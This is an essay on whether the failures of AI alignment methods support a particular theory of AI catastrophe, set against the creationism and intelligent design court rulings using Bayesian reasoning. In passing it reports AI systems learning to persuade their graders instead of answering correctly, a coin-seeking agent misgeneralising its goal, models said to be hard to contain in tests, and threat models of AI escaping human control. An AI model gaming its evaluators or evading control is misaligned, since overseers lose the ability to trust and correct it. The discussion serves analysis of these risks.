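# Whether the failure of alignment methods confirms a theory of AI risk, and what the intelligent design objection shows

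## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often point to the poor record of attempts to make AI systems safe. Some conclude only that the problem is hard. Others take the failures as support for a particular theory of why AI is dangerous and how it would lead to catastrophe. They argue that since every attempt has fallen short, the theory must be right. This is eliminative inference, which supports one explanation by ruling out its rivals. The favoured theory is the explanation the reasoner hopes to support.

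Suppose a firm wants a program that answers customers' questions truthfully. Its engineers reward the program for answers that reviewers mark as good, and the answers become flattering instead of accurate. They write a list of rules, and the answers technically follow the rules but still mislead. They set a second program to check the first, and it misses half the false answers. Nothing in the program's behaviour looked like seeking power, but a commentator who has long held that every capable AI comes to seek power says the failures prove him right. The reviewers may have had only ten seconds for each answer and liked the pleasant ones, or somebody may have written the rules in an afternoon. The failures could have happened in much the same way whether or not the commentator's theory was true.

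Critics of intelligent design, the movement that credits the complexity of life to a designer, objected to an argument with a similar structure. They said that evidence against evolution is not evidence for design, because both could be false. American courts later made the same objection. Whether it also applies to the AI argument depends on exactly what that argument claims. Explaining that claim requires a few terms.

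### Models, training and alignment

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or actions. Most models today learn from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text and other material, which gives it a broad base of information. Then they refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't.

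Nobody writes down how an AI model will behave. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Kraus (2025) points out that engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but no one can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviours they encode. So when a model misbehaves, its developers have to infer the cause, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about that inference.

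Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. An alignment method is a technique for doing this, such as rewarding the answers that reviewers approve. Saying that a system has "goals" need not imply that it has feelings. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it does things like protect its queen and lay traps. A model is misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend.

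Yudkowsky and Soares use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. It does not exist yet. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that the two companies' strongest internal models had not far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, though in tests they had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. A theory of AI risk is a specific account of why and how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. The best-known theories are about superintelligence, but the alignment methods that failed were all tried on weaker systems.

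### Four claims and what each one needs

Anyone who starts from a failed method and wants to arrive at a theory has to establish four things on the way:

1. This method failed.
2. All known methods fail.
3. No method available in time will work.
4. The favoured theory explains why.

None of these follows automatically from the one before it, and even the claim that a single method failed requires a standard of success. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Such a method has failed if the standard is a guarantee that would hold for a superintelligence, but it has partly worked if the standard is fewer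 false answers to customers. Either standard may be reasonable, but an argument that switches between them can make the list of failures look longer than it is.

Generalizing from the failure of one method to the failure of all known methods requires the premise that the others have also failed a fair test, or that they share the flaw that made this one fail. The evidence that nothing yet works reliably is strong. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will follow instructions. This means that no method has been proven to work, which is a weaker finding than that each has failed a decisive test. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific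 problem and list work under way on several fronts, including techniques for examining a model's internal parts, the use of some AI systems to oversee others, and systems that make predictions without acting as agents. Some of this work is too new to have failed many tests. The difference between an unproven method and a refuted one may not matter to someone deciding whether to release a model tomorrow, but it does matter to someone inferring a theory from the failures.

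The claim that no method will work *in time* is shakier still, because it covers methods nobody has invented. It requires forecasting both the research and the deadline. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hope more powerful models will themselves work out how to build safer successors. Yudkowsky and Soares think this hope is misplaced. In Kraus's account, they grant that AI could help researchers look inside models, but say that seeing a problem is not the same as fixing it. They add that an AI able to discover alignment techniques for a superintelligence unaided would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out intermediate systems that are capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone.

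This rests on a disagreement about how abruptly the danger arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on methods that worked for weaker systems to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. The comparison holds if there is a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones able to kill everyone. Without such a break, developers might carry their methods from one generation of models to the next, correcting them as they go. Kraus fairly complains that the book does not make clear why we should expect the break.

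The deadline also depends partly on what people choose to do. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Delay gives research more time to succeed. Mills's sources, who know the failures at first hand, agreed that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some of them believe the problem is fixable, while others are unconvinced and want companies to stop training new models.

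Even showing that every method fails would not establish why they fail. If every antibiotic fails on a patient, the doctors know that the illness is hard to treat, but not whether the cause is a resistant bacterium, a virus or spoiled drugs. The argument for the favoured theory therefore needs the premise that it explains the failures better than the alternatives do. A researcher can also hold either the theory or the pessimism without the other. One might accept that training gives AI systems strange goals and still expect a future technique to find and remove them. Another might despair of finding any technique and have no settled view of the cause.

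### Why a method is not a rival of a theory

Eliminative inference supports a hypothesis by ruling out its competitors, so it matters what counts as a competitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats hypotheses as competitors when they address the same subject matter and disagree about at least part of it. It endorses a modest version of Sherlock Holmes's maxim: when rigorous evidence makes all the credible alternatives highly unlikely by comparison, the remaining hypothesis is very probably true, however implausible it first seemed.

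An alignment method is something engineers do, such as rewarding a program for answers that reviewers like. It is neither true nor false, and it does not explain why AI systems misbehave, so ruling it out does not eliminate any possible explanation.

A related hypothesis, "M is enough", is that applying method M suffices to make the system pursue the intended goals. When M fails, this hypothesis is false, at least for M as these engineers applied it. But many explanations are compatible with M not being enough.

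Bengio and colleagues describe two ways alignment can fail, each with an experiment. In goal misspecification, developers give a model a goal that only imperfectly captures what they intended. In one study, systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people grading them, but not at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same rewards, so training favoured neither. Better feedback is a natural remedy for the first problem, and more varied training for the second. Someone told only that "the method failed" could not tell which problem had occurred, let alone infer what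 a superintelligence would want.

Poor execution also belongs on the list. Evidence bears on a hypothesis only together with facts about how the test was run and assumptions that connect the hypothesis to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this as P(e | h·c·b), the probability of the result *e* given the hypothesis *h*, the test conditions *c* and the background assumptions *b*. For example, a doctor can interpret a blood test only with some idea of how each disorder affects the blood. Similarly, "M is enough" predicts good behaviour only if we assume that the engineers carried M out properly. If the behaviour is bad, the method may be inadequate or the engineers may have carried it out poorly, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

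Bengio and colleagues note that those who deploy AI may face pressure to invest less in safeguards when these are costly or slow to develop. Marks says that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Alignment methods applied under these conditions may fail for reasons that have little to do with the nature of machine minds.

Failures still count against theories that predict ordinary methods will mostly succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this way in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a list of chatbot misbehaviour fits their "alien drives" theory and not the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The alien-drives theory holds that training gives AIs strange goals that only partly overlap with being helpful,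 and that these goals would prove lethal in a superintelligence. This argument does compare two theories, though there may be others worth comparing.

### Three conclusions that come apart

Someone might conclude from the failure of alignment methods that alignment is hard, that catastrophe is likely, or that one specific theory of AI risk is true. The intelligent design objection applies directly to the third conclusion. It gives no reason to think that alignment is easy or that the danger is small.

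Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, distinguishes the difficulty of alignment from the danger of extinction. Nolan reports him as saying that the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. He personally puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at "greater than 10 percent". This is alarming, but he is not claiming that extinction is more likely than not. His estimate is a lower bound and covers only ten years, so he may well think the eventual risk is higher.

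According to Bengio and colleagues, AI could escape human control for good only if a system had the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it that way, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. Misalignment supplies only the propensity, so it is not enough for a catastrophe. Kraus likewise separates the difficulty of alignment from whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and from what happens before anyone builds one. Companies could guard their models more closely, other AI systems might get in the way, and public alarm might bring regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, and they doubt that anyone could steer the other AI systems well enough to keep them on our side. They may be right, but these are arguments about power and strategy, and no number of failed alignment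 methods can substitute for them.

Catastrophe could also be likely even if the favoured theory is false. A person might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, or use one to help make a biological weapon. The theory could also be true without a catastrophe happening. Yudkowsky and Soares predict catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, but they propose an international treaty that, if it worked, would stop anyone from doing so.

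A specific theory of AI risk can be wrong even if the danger is real, because it also makes claims about which goals the system would have, how training would produce them and why they would be lethal. Each added claim can only make the theory less probable, but people don't always judge it that way. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical figure rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about this happening because humanity lost control of advanced AI. Taken at face value, these answers are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

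## How ruling out one explanation changes the probability of the others

The argument from failed methods relies on the rule that if exactly one of a set of explanations must be true, their probabilities add up to 1. When evidence makes one explanation less probable, the others together must become more probable by the same amount. The argument assumes that the favoured theory gains this probability. Whether it does depends on what else is in the set and how strongly each explanation led us to expect the evidence.

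### Bayes' theorem and the catch-all

Call the favoured theory T and the evidence E. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of T for someone who has learned E:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(T) is the prior probability, which is how probable T was before the evidence came in. The bar means "given", so P(T | E), the posterior probability, is how probable T is given the evidence E. P(E | T), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence is if T is true. People easily confuse the likelihood with the posterior, but the two can differ greatly. If it is raining, the pavement is almost certainly wet, but if the pavement is wet on a sunny morning, someone has probably been watering the plants. P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall, before anyone knew which explanation was true.

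To confirm a theory is to raise its probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, define it this way: E confirms T if the posterior is higher than the prior. Dividing both sides of the theorem by P(T) shows when that happens:

P(T | E) / P(T) = P(E | T) / P(E)

Evidence E confirms a theory T exactly when E is more probable given T than it is overall. T can still be very improbable after it is confirmed. A lottery ticket that matches the first two numbers drawn has a much better chance of winning than it had before the draw, but it will still almost certainly lose.

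The other explanations enter through P(E), which is an average of all the likelihoods, weighted by the priors. Let A be the hypothesis that current alignment methods suffice. T implies that they fall short, so A and T cannot both be true. But both could be false, so the sum needs a third term:

P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | C) × P(C)

C is the catch-all hypothesis that every explanation on the list is false and something unlisted, which may not have been proposed yet, is true. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, credits the name to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony and explains it as "none of the above". Shimony wanted a theory of scientific reasoning that was open-minded without being gullible. In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, he restates his central principle that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a prior high enough that the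 investigation could end in its acceptance.

When only A and T are on the list, C is broad. It includes known explanations that the reasoner has left out, such as careless execution, and unconceived alternatives, which are serious explanations that nobody has thought of yet.

It is hard to put numbers on the catch-all. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints an exchange, first published in 1962, between the statisticians G. A. Barnard and L. J. Savage. Barnard doubted that anyone can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list with "something else", and that this works well enough if one honestly thinks "something else" rather improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody knows. Salmon calls the likelihood of evidence on the catch-all "utterly intractable",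 because to estimate it we would have to predict the future of science. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Shimony himself suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. The figures for C in the examples below are therefore invented, and show only what follows from a given opinion about C.

### Elimination as a matter of degree

An observation eliminates a hypothesis completely when the two contradict each other. Galileo observed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which could not happen in Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre. The likelihood of that observation under Ptolemy's system was 0, so Bayes' theorem gives the system a posterior of 0 whatever its prior. But few hypotheses rule out any observation completely. "Current methods suffice" is compatible with an occasional bad answer, just as "this coin is fair" is compatible with ten heads in a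 row.

The philosopher James Hawthorne, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, argues that Bayesian reasoning is itself a form of elimination, one that can handle such cases. A hypothesis need not contradict the evidence to drop out. It is enough that the evidence was far less probable on that hypothesis than on some rival. Hawthorne's basic rule compares two hypotheses at a time:

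P(A | E) / P(T | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | T)] × [P(A) / P(T)]

The first bracket, the likelihood ratio, contains everything the evidence contributes. The second compares how plausible the two hypotheses were beforehand. We can use the rule to work out how strong the evidence must be to overcome a given difference in initial plausibility. Suppose A starts out a hundred times as plausible as T. Evidence more than 100,000 times as probable given T as given A is then enough to push A below one chance in a thousand. The modest version of Holmes's maxim requires evidence that pushes every credible rival this low.

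On this view, we reject a theory only by comparing it with others. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) illustrates the point with two planets. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and astronomers saved the laws by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but no hidden planet fitted the observations. General relativity made Mercury's motion highly probable without any adjustable numbers, and it replaced Newton's theory. Mercury's motion could not have singled out general relativity by itself, because nobody had conceived of that theory when astronomers first noticed the discrepancy, and for decades the right answer was in the catch-all.

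Patrick Forber, another philosopher of science, gives elimination a narrower role. In *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference* (2022), he accepts that statistical evidence is a problem for eliminative inference, but argues that strict, deductive elimination still helps to frame a test by setting the context in which scientists weigh the statistical evidence. For instance, a firm's records might prove that its engineers applied an alignment method to a misbehaving program, which rules out the explanation that the method was never applied. To choose among the remaining explanations, the firm needs evidence that is more likely under some of them than under others. Although Forber treats elimination as a preliminary step and not, like Hawthorne, as the whole process, on both accounts ruling out A doesn't settle how T compares with the other surviving explanations.

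### A theory can gain support and still be probably false

Suppose someone gives A a prior of 0.5, T a prior of 0.2 and C a prior of 0.3. Then a trial of the current methods goes so badly that A cannot be true. Suppose also that the result is neutral between T and C: each made it equally probable, say 0.8. The overall probability of the evidence is

P(E) = (0 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

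The posterior probability of T is 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4, and that of C is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. The choice of 0.8 doesn't affect these results, because any likelihood that T and C share cancels out.

The probability of T has doubled, so the evidence against A was evidence for T. But T is still more likely false than true, because the probability of C has doubled too. C was one and a half times as probable as T before the trial and still is, so the trial gave no reason to prefer T to the other possible explanations of the failure.

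In the same way, Galileo's discovery made Copernicus's system more probable by eliminating Ptolemy's. But Salmon points out that the phases of Venus were just as certain under Tycho Brahe's system, in which the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. The phases therefore gave no reason to choose Copernicus over Tycho. Another observation of the period favoured Tycho. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but no one could see this shift. Copernicans had to suppose that the stars were extremely far away. They were right, but this understandably looked like an excuse.

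More failures of the same kind would not help T. Once A is gone, a second failed trial that T and C made equally probable leaves them at 0.4 and 0.6, and so does a fiftieth. Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, gives the general limit. Without evidence against the catch-all, T can rise no higher than

P(T) / (P(T) + P(C))

which here is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If the catch-all starts out at least as probable as T, the limit is one half or less. A person in that position could watch every alignment method in the world fail and still have no right to think T more likely than not.

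The probability of T can rise even when the evidence favours C over T. Suppose the failed trial had a probability of 0.4 given T and 0.8 given C. T would still rise, from 0.2 to 0.25, because it would gain part of the probability that A lost. C would rise to 0.75. A report that the trial confirmed T would be correct, but seriously misleading if it didn't mention that C rose more.

To do better, T needs evidence that it predicts and C does not. Once A is ruled out, evidence 1.5 times as probable given T as given C would make T as probable as C. Raising T's probability to 0.9 would take evidence 13.5 times as probable given T as given C. Such evidence is available only if T implies something definite about what we should observe. The philosopher Elliott Sober has demanded the same of intelligent design.

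### Evidence against the rival can also count against the theory

In the first example, T became more probable as A became less probable, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose the priors are the same, but the program that answers customers' questions for the firm discussed earlier now gives false answers only to customers of one regional office. This would be surprising if the alignment methods suffice (A), so we might put its probability at 0.1. It would be even more surprising if capable AI comes to seek power (T), since there is little power to gain from misleading one office, so we might put that probability at 0.05. The catch-all (C) includes ordinary possibilities like a corrupted file at that office, so we might put the probability given C at 0.6.

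| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current methods suffice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | about 0.21 |
| T: the favoured theory | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | about 0.04 |
| C: the catch-all | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.24, which is P(E), and dividing each by 0.24 gives the posteriors. A has lost more than half its probability, as the commentator who believes in T would have hoped. But T has lost almost four fifths of its own, because its likelihood of 0.05 is far below P(E). T has also fallen relative to A, which was two and a half times as probable as T and is now five times as probable.

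Leaving C off the list gives the wrong result. With A and T as the only options, their priors become 0.71 and 0.29, and the same evidence moves them to 0.83 and 0.17. The false answers would then look like evidence that current methods work better than we thought. Hawthorne shows that a probability calculated from a partial list is only an upper limit on the real one. A hypothesis that is improbable on the partial list is therefore improbable on any fuller list, but one that beats all its listed rivals may still lose to an unlisted one.

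Wenmackers and Romeijn give a more everyday example. A food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in three thousand if it is careless, so the results favour carelessness by more than three million to one. She then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Wenmackers and Romeijn give no priors, but suppose that before testing she would have given contamination a probability of 1 percent and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. After the tests, contamination is about 98 percent probable, and carelessness has fallen from nearly 50 percent to less than 2. The five positive tests almost rule out a careful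 kitchen, but they are also evidence against a careless one.

Even if the inspector had judged in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable, as Savage advised, she would still have gone wrong. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show how badly that advice can fail with the example of an urn holding a million billion balls. On the leading theory, which has a prior of about one half, every ball but one is marked A and the other is marked Z. The next theory is the same with B in place of A, and so on through the alphabet, with each theory about half as probable as the one before. On the last theory, which has a prior of about 15 in a billion, every ball is marked Z. Someone then draws a Z. If we leave out the last few theories as too unlikely to matter, the A theory stays at about one half, because all the remaining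 theories made a Z equally improbable. Its probability drops below one in a million once we include the theories we left out.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that we may ignore very improbable theories only if some theory we have kept makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if we are sure that no theory outside the calculation makes it very probable. They suspect that scientists facing a surprising result often cannot meet either condition. AI misbehaviour that every listed theory makes improbable is therefore a poor basis for arguing by elimination, because the list may be missing a theory.

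### When the inference works

"Evidence against a rival is never evidence for a theory" is therefore too strong. Evidence against A is always evidence for the denial of A, the claim that current methods do not suffice. The probability of that claim rose from 0.5 to 1 in the first example and to 0.79 in the second. But the denial of A is true if either T or C is true, so it is a mistake to credit the whole gain to T.

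E raises the probability of T only if E is more probable given T than given that T is false. These probabilities were 0.8 and 0.3 in the first example, so T became more probable, and 0.05 and about 0.29 in the second, so it became less probable. For T to end up more likely true than false, its prior times its likelihood must exceed the sum of the same products for all the other explanations, including the catch-all.

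Salmon suggests that scientists can avoid the catch-all by only comparing one theory with another. They can then use the ratio rule, in which C does not appear. The evidence about the regional office favours A over T by two to one, whatever anyone thinks about C. This is often enough to decide which of two theories to work on, but it only ranks them, and the better one may still be bad. Barnard, who preferred likelihoods to probabilities, accepted that likelihoods give the odds on one hypothesis against another, but not against "the rest of the universe".

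The inference is strongest when the list is complete. If either A or T must be true, the probability of C is 0, and ruling out A makes T certain. Anything that counts against A then counts for T. If a letter is in one of two drawers, finding the first one empty shows that it is in the second. A nearly complete list can work almost as well. If the catch-all had started at 0.02 in the first example, with A at 0.78 and T still at 0.2, the neutral failure of A would have raised T to 0.91. But the evidence must still be roughly neutral between C and T. If the failure had been 20 times as probable given C as given T, T would have risen to only 0.33.

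A useful list of explanations has to be complete, and each explanation has to be specific enough to have a likelihood. "A or not A" covers every possibility but tells us little. Ruhmkorff's example is the hypothesis that the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion across the sky. This hypothesis could be false in many ways, some of which would make the stars appear to shift over the year and some of which would not, so there is no straightforward way to test its denial. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a philosophy talk, describes a familiar worry that eliminative reasoning only moves the difficulty to drawing up the list.

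The list of explanations can be extended, however. At the end of the first example, T was at 0.4 and the catch-all, C, was at 0.6. Suppose someone then works out a new explanation, D. One way to make room for it is what the philosopher John Earman calls "shaving off", where D's probability is subtracted from the catch-all's and the others stay the same. If D gets 0.25, C drops to 0.35 and T stays at 0.4. Now suppose an experiment rules out D and is neutral between T and what remains of C. T rises to 0.53, above the limit that held when C was a single block. Someone can therefore argue honestly for T by elimination if they work out specific explanations within the catch-all and test them, which is harder than collecting more failures of A.

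Ruhmkorff notes that discovering a serious explanation nobody had thought of might be a reason to *raise* the probability of the catch-all, because there may be others. We would need historical evidence to know how often this has happened in a field. Shimony would resist routinely setting the catch-all's probability very high. He argued that giving seriously proposed hypotheses no preference over ones nobody has suggested amounts to doubting that people can make good guesses about the world at all, and that we have little to gain from such doubt.

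## How courts rejected the step from evolution's failures to intelligent design

Arguing by elimination works best with a complete list of explanations, and in the 1970s American creationists claimed to have one. They said life is either the work of a creator or the product of evolution, so evidence against evolution is evidence for creation. Henry Morris, the director of the Institute for Creation Research in San Diego, first advocated this two-model argument, and his colleague Richard Bliss wrote a doctoral dissertation about it. Arkansas wrote the argument into law in 1981 with Act 590, which required the state's public schools to give "balanced treatment" to "creation-science" and "evolution-science". A group of clergy, parents and teachers sued, and in January 1982 a federal judge, William Overton, struck the Act down.

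### Two models in Arkansas

Overton (1982), in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, called the two-model approach a "contrived dualism". He described it as assuming that life either was or was not the work of a creator, and those two options cover every possibility. But the Arkansas Act defined creation science as much more than the claim that there is a creator. Its definition also included a worldwide flood, a young earth, separate ancestry for humans and apes, and fixed limits to how far any kind of animal can change. A person could believe in a creator and reject all of these, or reject evolution and have no opinion about the flood. The Act's definitions of creation science and evolution therefore left out some possibilities, but the creationists argued as if one of the two had to be true.

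The Act's version of evolution had a similar fault. It included the claim that mutation and natural selection are sufficient to produce today's living things from simpler ones, and the Act listed the insufficiency of those two processes as part of creation science. Francisco Ayala and Stephen Jay Gould testified that they and other biologists already knew of other evolutionary processes, such as genetic drift, in which a gene becomes more or less common by chance. The Act therefore counted an ordinary finding of evolutionary biology as evidence for creation.

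The state's lawyers relied heavily on a calculation that life was extraordinarily unlikely to arise from a chance combination of chemicals. Overton allowed that the figures might be impressive evidence against that particular theory, but he thought it took a "leap of faith" to get from there to a doctrine that includes a flood and a young earth. The calculation has no bearing on either. He took a similar view of Robert Gentry's discovery of haloes left by radioactive polonium in granite. The haloes seemed not to fit the usual methods of dating rocks, but in the ten years or so since Gentry published, no one had turned them into a hypothesis that would explain a young earth. Overton regarded them as a minor mystery that would eventually be solved.

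The state also called the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, presumably because he was a critic of evolutionary theory, but his testimony damaged its case. He believed that comets had brought genetic material to the earth from interstellar dust and that such material still affects life here. Few scientists accepted this, but it was a third option, and the state had argued that there were only two. Wickramasinghe also said that "no rational scientist" would explain the earth's geology by a worldwide flood or believe that the planet was less than a million years old. He doubted evolution and still rejected creation science, which should have been impossible if evidence against one were evidence for the other.

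Overton's ruling applied only to Arkansas. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down a similar law in Louisiana, and after that no state could require its public schools to teach creation science.

### Irreducible complexity

The school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted six to three to make students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of other theories, including intelligent design. It then ordered that biology classes hear a short statement directing students to *Of Pandas and People*, a textbook that argues for design. Eleven parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III heard six weeks of evidence in 2005.

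Jones (2005), in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, ruled that the district's intelligent design policy unconstitutionally endorsed religion. He also ruled that intelligent design is not science, on three grounds, each of which he considered sufficient. Supporters of intelligent design appeal to supernatural causes, their central argument repeats the contrived dualism of creation science, which treated evidence against evolution as evidence for creation, and scientists have refuted their attacks on evolution. He took no position on whether intelligent design is true.

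Jones's second ground was that intelligent design rests on a false dichotomy, the assumption that "to the extent evolutionary theory is discredited, ID is confirmed". He concluded that "arguments against evolution are not arguments for design". As a rule about probability, this is too strong, because design could still gain some of the probability that evolution lost.

Most of the scientific testimony was about an argument by Michael Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University and the school board's leading expert. Behe calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts that contribute to a basic function and it effectively stops working when any one of them is removed. A mousetrap is an example, since it catches no mice without its spring. Behe argues that evolution could not have built such a system directly, by small changes to an earlier version. The earlier version would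 have lacked a part and so would not have worked, and natural selection can preserve only what already works. In his view, the system would therefore have had to appear all at once.

Kenneth Miller, a biologist at Brown University, testified for the parents. He grants in *Ken Miller's Guest Post, Part Two* that Behe's argument against evolution would be powerful if an incomplete system did nothing useful. But Behe's definition supports only the narrower claim that an incomplete system does not do the *same* thing as the complete one. An earlier version might have been useful for something else.

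In what biologists call exaptation, a structure evolves while serving one function, then changes or gains a part and takes on another. Kevin Padian, a palaeontologist, gave the court the example of the small bones in the mammalian middle ear, which were once jawbones. These bones were useful in the jaw all along, so natural selection never had to preserve a useless fraction of an ear. It is hard to see what use the first bone would have been only if we imagine the ear being assembled from nothing, one bone at a time. Jones found that Behe had ruled out this well-documented route "by definitional fiat". Behe was arguing by elimination, but he had excluded this explanation without testing it.

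Behe himself described a related problem in a 2001 reply to his critics. He wrote that his definition concerned removing parts from a working system, while the difficult task for evolution was to bring parts together into a new one. He hoped to repair this defect in later work but had not done so by the time of the trial four years later.

### Three systems in court

Behe's best-known case is the bacterial flagellum, a tail that some bacteria rotate like a propeller to swim. Miller pointed to the type III secretory system, a structure that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. It resembles part of the flagellum and works without the rest, so it might be descended from something that came before the flagellum. Scott Minnich, a microbiologist at the University of Idaho who testified for the board, agreed that scientists were seriously investigating whether either structure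 had evolved from the other or both came from a common ancestor.

*Intelligent Design Will Survive* (DeWolf, West and Luskin, 2007) is the fullest published defence of the movement's case. All three writers were affiliated with the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, which had opposed the Dover policy. They reply that some biologists doubt that the secretory system came first, and that even if it did, the leap from it to a flagellum is huge. They quote a comparison by the mathematician William Dembski, a leading design theorist: discovering Hawaii does not show that one can walk from Los Angeles to Tokyo.

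DeWolf and colleagues point out that a scientific review published the year after the trial acknowledged that researchers had scarcely begun to consider how flagella evolved. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that biologists have explained the flagellum. But Behe originally claimed that a direct route was impossible because the intermediate stages would not work, and a single working intermediate is enough to damage that claim. DeWolf and colleagues say he never denied that parts of a system could have functions of their own. If so, he is arguing only that the remaining steps look too large, which is a judgement about probability and needs some estimate of how large they are.

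The evidence on blood clotting was more direct. Behe had described the clotting cascade, a chain of proteins that activate one another, as irreducibly complex. Miller cited studies going back to 1969 which found that blood clots in whales and dolphins without one part of the cascade, and in puffer fish without three. Jones concluded that Behe had probably redefined the system to avoid this evidence.

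In his 1996 book *Darwin's Black Box*, Behe wrote that the scientific literature had "no answers" to the question of how the immune system originated. At the trial, Miller described research that traces part of the immune system to transposons, stretches of DNA that can move within the genome. During cross-examination, Eric Rothschild, a lawyer for the parents, handed Behe fifty-eight articles on the evolution of the immune system, followed by books and textbook chapters on the subject. Jones wrote that Behe simply insisted that this evidence was not "good enough".

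The transcript, in Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, is more favorable to Behe on this point. The phrase "good enough" was Rothschild's. Behe called the articles excellent, or assumed they were, but said they addressed a different subject. He wanted to know whether *random* mutation and natural selection could have built the system. An article showing that an immune gene resembles a transposon is good evidence about where the gene came from, but it does not by itself establish that every change was random. This distinction matters to the many supporters of intelligent design who accept common ancestry.

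Behe demanded a level of detail from evolutionary explanations that he did not ask of design. He wanted a "step-by-step, mutation by mutation analysis", together with the population size at the time, the advantage each mutation gave, any harm it did, and "many other such questions". That standard is too strict, just as a detective who had to account for every footstep would never solve a burglary. Behe also told Rothschild that he had not read the books, though he strongly doubted that they contained what he wanted, and that he did not think it would be fruitful to do such a study himself. According to Jones, he admitted that no peer-reviewed article gives a detailed account of how the design of any biological system occurred.

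DeWolf and colleagues searched the articles for gaps and found one. A 2004 paper in *Nature* described how a common type of protein structure became a core component of immune receptors in jawed vertebrates, and called this innovation "as yet untraceable". This is hard to reconcile with Jones's statement that studies had confirmed each element of the evolutionary explanation, which he should have worded more cautiously. But it adds no support for design, because a missing step in the history of the immune system would favour design only if design gave us more reason to expect the gap than ordinary ignorance does.

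### A test of evolution

Even if Behe had been right about all three systems, that would not have been evidence of design. Minnich, who testified for the same side, conceded that irreducible complexity "is not a test of intelligent design; it's a test of evolution". Scientists can test it by looking for working intermediates. If they find one, Behe's objection to evolution fails in that case, but a designer might still have made the system. If they don't, evolution has a problem, but they have learned nothing about a designer. Jones concluded that a testable argument against evolution does not make design testable.

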